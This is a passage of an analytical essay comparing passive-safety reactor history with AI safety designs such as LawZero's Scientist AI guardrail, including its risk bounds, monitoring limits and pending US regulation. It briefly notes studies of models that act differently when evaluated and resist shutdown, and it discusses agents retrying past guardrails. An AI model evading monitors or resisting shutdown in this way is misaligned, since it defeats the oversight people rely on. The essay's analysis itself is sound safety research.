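The first, called contextualization, is to relabel the data. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else is labeled as something somebody said. If a web page claims that the Earth is flat, the system learns that a certain author made the claim on a certain date, and has to assess separately whether it is true. A passage in which a character begs not to die becomes evidence about people and their stories, instead of a pattern to copy.

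The other is a training rule they call consequence invariance. Training may reward the system for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after somebody uses its answers. The system can still predict the effects of an answer.

Separate code that people can inspect would carry out any action the system needs, such as running a search. A guardrail would compare the predicted risk of harm from releasing an answer with the risk from withholding it. The comparison uses log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability of harm. On this scale, a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 counts about as much as a rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, so the guardrail can react to a large relative increase in a small risk.

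### What the safety argument proves

The 2026 paper calls a predictor dangerous if it would cause serious harm even behind the guardrail. The authors prove, under stated assumptions, that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, among the predictors that random initial settings could produce. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

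The paper predicts that *R* will be tiny because the harms it considers require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a harmful plan could succeed only if the guardrail missed the danger in 12 separate checks, with a one in ten chance of missing it each time. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of all 12 happening would be one in a trillion. But one neural network performs all the checks, and a single false belief in it could cause every mistake, just as one flood can disable two pumps. The paper allows for this in *C*, and argues that *C* should be small because nothing in the training rewards harm. This is plausible, but the value of the bound depends on how large *C* and *R* are in a real system.

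The proof also covers less than the word "safe" suggests. It measures harm against the best prediction possible from the available data, so an honest system could miss a hazard that its data did not reveal. It does not cover misuse, attacks through misleading inputs, or agents that people build around the predictor. The algorithm for contextualization, on which the rest depends, is incomplete, and the paper gives only the requirements it would have to meet.

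The design offers an answer to the problem OpenAI found with Astra's written reasoning. A Scientist AI would explain a prediction through a chain of statements, each with its own probability, and those probabilities would feed into the final answer. Training would penalise a chain that sounded good but did not support its conclusion. The paper concedes that the network might still hold beliefs it could not put into words, which would not appear in any explanation.

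### What LawZero has built, raised and measured

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop non-agentic AI. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Patriquin (2026) reported that about 40 people worked there in July 2026 and that they had not settled on a product. LawZero aimed first to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models, and might build an entirely new model later.

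LawZero's funding has grown much faster than its published results. It started with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million after a grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026 (LawZero, 2026). In September, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million for more researchers and computing infrastructure, according to LawZero's funding announcement (2026). LawZero will also open an office in Berlin. In the announcement, the German minister for digitalisation described the goal as "an inherently safe artificial intelligence", using a term that the IAEA discourages for whole reactors.

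In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed three works. Two describe the Scientist AI. In the third, researchers disturbed existing language models' internal signals during a particular sentence, by blanking some out or adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed, or which method they had used. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to tell blanking from noise.

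Developers have used blanking during training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so a model that can distinguish the two might also be able to detect whether it is in training, and behave differently when it is not. The experiment therefore gives another reason to worry about ordinary models, but it does not test whether a Scientist AI would work. None of the listed works reports measurements from a trained Scientist AI, so its accuracy and its performance as a guardrail remain predictions.

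### Can an honest answer still steer people?

A system without goals can still affect the world through its answers. Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it published 2 percent, depositors would stay calm and the chance would be 2 percent. If it published 90 percent, depositors would rush to withdraw their money and the chance would be 90 percent. Either forecast would be accurate once published, so requiring accuracy is not enough to determine which one to publish.

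In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the Scientist AI to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. This removes any benefit from manipulating people, but the forecast may be wrong in the real world, where people can read it and act on it. They also proposed that a second copy of the system check each answer and withhold any that would influence events unethically, such as a forecast that could swing an election.

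The 2026 paper treats publishing a forecast as an event whose effects the system can predict. If several forecasts would each come true if published, code outside the predictor chooses among them by written rules, mainly about safety. People can inspect this choice, though the published forecast still influences events. Whoever writes the rules has considerable power, and the mathematics doesn't determine who that should be.

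### Can someone turn a predictor into an agent?

Someone could ask a Scientist AI what to do next to reach a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The Scientist AI would then be part of an agent, even though it has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues raised this problem in their 2025 paper and wrote that preventing it would take guardrails based on the Scientist AI, security around access to it, and laws.

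These are reasonable precautions, but the first two resemble the safeguards that developers already put around agents, and they can fail in similar ways. The 2026 paper says that its guarantees do not stop people from using the predictor in an agentic system. The proposal therefore protects better against goals that emerge by accident than against goals that people supply. This weakness matters less where agents of similar ability are already on sale, because an attacker would gain little by converting the predictor. A predictor far more capable than any agent on the market would be much more tempting to steal.

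### Are agents simply more useful?

Companies want AI that completes work, and a system that only answers questions leaves the work to somebody else. In Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio says the choice between accepting agents and giving up the benefits of AI is a false one. The 2025 paper supports this with an example from research. A system that estimates its own uncertainty can help identify which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories, and people can then run it.

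This answer is good for science but weaker for office work or programming, where buyers pay to have the task done. Bengio seems to recognise the commercial problem. Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that he acknowledges most leading laboratories still prefer agents, under pressure from the prospect of immediate profits and lower costs. The 2025 paper adds military rivalry to these pressures and concludes that only global coordination can overcome them. Bengio and his co-authors hope that countries would agree more easily if they could get many of AI's benefits without agents. Bengio has since gone further, and in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* he calls for a slowdown in AI development.

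Using a Scientist AI as a guardrail largely avoids this objection, because companies could keep their agents. But in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with companies that have far more money, even though its method is not meant to start from an existing language model. Its customers would also have to pay to run a second powerful system alongside each agent.

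LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that the staff would open champagne if other companies' models became so safe that nobody needed to buy LawZero's product.

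## How far the reactor history applies to AI agents

The light-water vendors adopted cooling without AC power, the feature that had made their rivals attractive, and kept their market. The companies already selling AI agents seem to be in the same position. They keep adding safeguards, while Scientist AI, the safer alternative, exists mostly on paper. If the parallel holds, these companies will add whatever safety features people want to their agents, and Scientist AI will lose out as PIUS did.

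The analogy holds only if the reasons light-water reactors survived, or equivalent ones, also apply to AI. The argument also concludes both that agents will keep their market and that they will become much safer, and the first could be true without the second. That nearly happened with reactors, since only about 2 percent of the world's power reactors rely on passive systems for all their emergency cooling.

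The argument and the judgments about its conditions are inferences from the two histories, except where a named source makes the point. None of the writers below makes the argument in this form.

### Making AI safe, or making safe AI

In *AI*, a talk to other researchers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2024) called "making AI safe" a conceptual trap. The phrase implies that AI systems arrive from elsewhere, like an alien spaceship, and that researchers then have to tame them. He wants developers to build AI that is safe by construction, and thinks the field should become more like aviation and nuclear power. A London Futurists podcast episode with him is titled *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*.

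Russell imagined an aviation industry that bred larger and larger birds instead of building aeroplanes. The birds could carry passengers but tended to eat them or drop them in the ocean. When the regulator asked for proof of safety, the breeders lobbied Congress to get rid of the regulations. AI companies similarly complain that nobody could meet a requirement for high confidence that their systems are safe. Russell answers that they chose a technology for which such confidence is impossible. Lidsky had criticized the light-water reactor on much the same grounds.

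The reactor history supports only part of Russell's argument. Nuclear regulators do require evidence of safety before a plant runs, as he wants for AI. But engineers developed the AP1000 by making an existing kind of reactor safer, and they largely succeeded. Russell could reply that they understood what they were changing, since they could calculate decay heat from a one-line formula, while nobody has a formula for a language model's goals. He would rather build AI from parts that people can analyse, or restrict it to choosing the next valid step in a mathematical proof. He has also proposed machines that defer to people because they remain unsure what people want, but he conceded that this approach was not ready to replace ChatGPT.

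*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar lesson from reactors. In its account, engineers added safety devices to designs with inherent weaknesses, and disasters such as Chernobyl then showed that this was not enough and led to research on reactors that were safe by design. It argues that AI developers should therefore teach a model values from the start of training instead of adding them at the end. For example, they could rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single "I" who learns from trusted teachers.

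This account leaves out the later history. ASEA-ATOM began work on PIUS seven years before Chernobyl, but nobody built it, and the light-water vendors added better safety devices to the kind of reactor they already sold. That history fits the approach that Aydin and colleagues reject at least as well as the one they recommend.

Other writers borrow less from the nuclear industry. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey, describes scholars who look to the industry's liability law and incident reporting system. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends defence in depth, the use of several different layers of protection. It also warns that reactors are hardware of a few well-understood types, while frontier AI is software that can take many forms and fail in many ways. A forum post, *Safe AIs through engineering principles*, suggests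 building AIs so limited that they are inherently safe, much as engineers avoid pushing a reactor design too far. The MHTGR's designers accepted a low power density for safety, and the reactor's high cost per kilowatt counted against it.

### Inherently safe design in machine learning

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied the engineering term directly. He defined safety as reducing both the risk of harmful events and the uncertainty that comes from not knowing how likely they are, and took four strategies from other branches of engineering:

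- Inherently safe design excludes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when an airship's builders avoid hydrogen.
- Safety reserves leave a margin between normal conditions and failure.
- Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it stops working, as a circuit does when its fuse blows.
- Procedural safeguards include audits, training and warnings.

The definition of inherently safe design is essentially the one the IAEA gave in 1991. The hazard Varshney considered was a model that learns quirks of its training data and then fails on real cases, for example in medical diagnosis. Designers could exclude some of that hazard by using interpretable models and leaving out factors that do not cause the outcome. The model might then be less accurate on data that resembles its training data.

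For safety reserves, a designer can choose the model *h* with the smallest value of

max over θ of [R(*h*, θ) − R*(θ)]

Here θ stands for the unknown conditions, R(*h*, θ) is the model's expected loss from errors under them, and R*(θ) is the lowest loss possible. Suppose one model is wrong in 2 percent of familiar cases and 20 percent of unfamiliar ones, and another is wrong in 4 percent of familiar cases and 6 percent of unfamiliar ones. If the best possible rates are 2 and 5 percent, the first model's error rate is up to 15 percentage points above the best possible, and the second's is up to 2 points above. The formula selects the second model, although the first makes fewer errors on familiar cases.

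By these definitions, most safeguards on AI agents control a hazard without removing it. A classifier that refers a doubtful action to a person is a form of safe fail, and an outside review is a procedural safeguard. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), a follow-up paper, does not count explaining and repairing a complex model afterwards as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses. The same objection applies to reading an agent's chain of thought.

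Keeping goals out of a predictor would make it inherently safe only against hazards that come from its own goals. The 2021 survey *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* cautions that conventional safety standards do not carry over directly to machine learning, and recommends limiting what a model is allowed to do. Developers could also exclude some hazards from agents this way, for example by denying an agent access to a bank account so that it cannot empty it.

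### What the reactor outcome depended on

Seven conditions helped light-water reactors incorporate passive cooling and keep their market. The last column is a judgement of how far each condition applies to AI agents in the United States in late 2026.

| Condition | Reactors | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The feature fits the existing product | The core stayed fairly ordinary | Holds for safeguards outside the model |
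| A regulator must approve it first | NRC certification and licences | Does not hold |
| Tests can confirm it | Scale models and full-size parts | Holds in part |
| The hazard is known and does not respond to the safeguard | Decay heat follows a known curve | Does not hold |
| A long gap in orders leaves time for redesign | No American orders in the 1980s or 1990s | Does not hold |
| Buyers prefer familiar technology | Utilities refused designs that needed a prototype | Buyers prefer agents, mainly because they do more |
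| Nobody pays for a prototype of the rival | PIUS found no sponsor | Does not hold |

AI developers have an advantage on the first condition. Classifiers, monitors and sandboxes are separate from the model, so a company can improve them without retraining it, whereas Westinghouse had to redesign several large parts of its plant. An external safeguard leaves any unwanted goals inside the model, just as passive cooling did not stop the fuel from producing decay heat. The comparison is much weaker for how the two hazards behave.

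### A hazard that can respond

Installing a monitor can change how an AI agent behaves, whereas installing a tank of water does not change a reactor's decay heat. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which models detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour, and others in which models resisted being shut down.

An agent can also try again. Suppose a guardrail blocks 99 percent of harmful attempts, and an agent makes 100 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The chance is higher if the agent learns from each failure. The operator can reduce it to 1 percent by having the system permanently stop the agent at the first blocked attempt, because the agent would then have to succeed on its first try. But every false alarm would then end a legitimate job.

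Sabotage was the one reactor hazard that could respond to safeguards, because an attacker can look for the weakest part of a plant and come back with better tools. PIUS was designed with sabotage in mind, but the light-water vendors mostly left that protection out. An agent that works around its safeguards is more like a saboteur than like decay heat, so the reactor history gives little reason to expect developers of an established product to adopt the protection that matters most.

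Some AI hazards don't involve an agent trying to defeat safeguards. An agent might delete the wrong file by mistake, for example, and ordinary checks may reduce such errors as reliably as better valves reduce leaks.

### What tests can show

AI developers can test the complete product at full scale thousands of times, and fairly cheaply, whereas Westinghouse could test only scale models and separate parts of the AP600.

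But Westinghouse had physical laws connecting its models to the plant, whereas no comparable law connects an agent's behaviour in tests to its behaviour at work. Suppose that an agent completed 54,000 test tasks, about the number in OpenAI's Codex simulation, without a serious fault. By a standard statistical rule, one could say with 95 percent confidence that it commits a serious fault in fewer than 3 in 54,000 tasks, or 1 in 18,000. That holds only if the real tasks are like the test tasks and the agent behaves the same way in both. Varshney pointed out in 2016, when the usual concern was unrepresentative data, that the first condition might not hold. The second may fail if the agent can recognise tests.

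The AP1000's gutter shows that reactor tests can also miss a mistake. But once somebody asked how much water would return to the tank, engineers could calculate the answer, and measuring the water could not change how it behaved.

### No licence to sell

An American utility cannot run a reactor without the NRC's permission, so vendors had a strong reason to prove that passive cooling worked. AI companies need no such permission. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing.

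Several proposals would change this:

- The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days and could take 30 more. If it missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway.
- A Senate draft would give the government power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
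- Anthropic, the company behind Claude, drafted a bill under which the Commerce Department could block a model only by going to a federal judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the near-term risk would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured.
- The bill closest to nuclear licensing comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would require approval before deployment, temporarily halt development of some advanced models and permanently ban superintelligence.

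The lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States*, a guide for companies, notes that none of the federal proposals has become law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Tam adds that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws put some pressure on developers to add safeguards, but an audit of a model already on sale is much weaker than a licence required before sale. Even the House bill allows at most 60 days for a review, whereas the AP600 took seven and a half years from application to certification.

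Weak regulation removes one incentive for absorption, but also some of the established product's protection from competitors. The NRC's backlog after Three Mile Island helped keep out unfamiliar reactors, whereas LawZero would not need to wait for a licence to sell a Scientist AI.

Insurers might do part of a regulator's job. According to Patriquin, major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI. Andrew Forde, who leads AI research at KPMG Canada, told him that people trust a bridge because they trust the inspections and professional rules behind it, and AI has nothing equivalent yet. If businesses could insure an agent only when it had certain safeguards, developers would have a commercial reason to add them. Such a requirement would resemble the nuclear liability rules that some AI scholars have studied, which often require operators to carry insurance.

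### Time, buyers and money

The gap in American reactor orders gave the light-water vendors years to work on designs without customers waiting for them. AI companies have had no such gap, and even the Hugging Face break-in did not cause a long one. A halt like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill might create time for redesign, but it would not automatically favour agents, because it would also give LawZero time to catch up.

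Familiarity matters less to AI buyers than it did to utilities. Hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots within a few years after they first appeared, and a company that dislikes one supplier's model can often switch to another without replacing much equipment. Even buyers who prefer agents might therefore switch to a safer system that does the same work. Aydin and colleagues see another commercial obstacle to building safety in from the start. Suppliers and their customers may want a neutral model that they can adapt to many products, and a model with deeply built-in values might be harder to adapt.

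The clearest difference from the 1980s is funding, because LawZero has found government sponsors and PIUS never did. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reports that the British government has also put £59 million into a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. The same review found only two papers on safety by design from the AI companies. GE, by contrast, developed both PRISM and the SBWR, so it could compare a new kind of reactor with an improved old one first-hand.

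The public money from Canada and Germany makes a working alternative to AI agents more likely, but it may only produce a better safeguard for agents, the established product. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that Scientist AI will first guard systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

### Replacement in months instead of decades

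Westinghouse needed 26 years to get from the AP600's licence application to a working AP1000. Even if every new reactor had passive cooling from now on, the old ones would stay in service for decades. If reactors last 60 years and are replaced at a steady rate, only a sixth of the fleet would have passive cooling after ten years. Leading AI companies, however, replace their models within months, so a good safeguard could reach nearly all their customers in a year.

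This speed favours absorption only if the safeguard keeps working. Gravity is as strong in an AP1000 as in an AP600, although the larger plant has less margin. But a safeguard for AI can lose its effect from one model to the next, as monitoring of written reasoning did when OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, so developers would have to absorb some safety features repeatedly.

AI models' short product lives also make them easier to replace. A utility that has spent billions on a reactor will run it for as long as it can, while an AI customer has little money tied up in last year's model. A second reactor costs nearly as much as the first, whereas a developer can copy a trained model almost for free. A Scientist AI would therefore not need the dozens of sales that a new reactor might need to become affordable. Its developers would still have to pay for the computing that each copy uses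 and persuade customers to rebuild software they had designed around agents.

Neither outcome is inevitable. Scientists might use a predictor while office workers and programmers keep using agents. Agents might also keep the whole market even if their safeguards are too weak, because nothing in the reactor history guarantees that an established product will become safe enough.

### Is a guardrail absorption?

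If Anthropic or Google attached a Scientist AI to its agents and let it block dangerous actions, this would be absorption in the sense used for reactors. It would go further than the light-water vendors did, because the AI company would be using the rival system itself. The vendors adopted their rivals' aim but used their own tanks and valves.

A Scientist AI is attractive because it has no goals to control, if its design works. But an agent that uses it as a guardrail could still have goals, so the combined system would control that hazard instead of excluding it. The guardrail would also have to run every time the agent acted, so in the IAEA's terms it is closer to a pump than to a tank that drains by itself.

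Bengio and colleagues recognised this limit in 2025, writing that more research was needed to learn whether a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially with an agent that hides its goals. They expected stronger guarantees to require limits on how developers build the agent, and suggested starting with a Scientist AI, turning it into an agent and keeping its guardrails. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes building such agents as a direction of LawZero's current research.

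That would make absorption hard to tell from replacement, because customers would still buy an agent, but one with a different core. A reasonable test is which model chooses the actions. If an ordinary language model chooses them and a Scientist AI only blocks some, the established technology has absorbed a safeguard. If a Scientist AI evaluates the possible plans and inspectable code carries out the chosen one, the established technology has been replaced, even if the product looks the same to users. LawZero's staff have not chosen between the two. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that one possibility is to work LawZero's methods into the models of companies such as Cohere.
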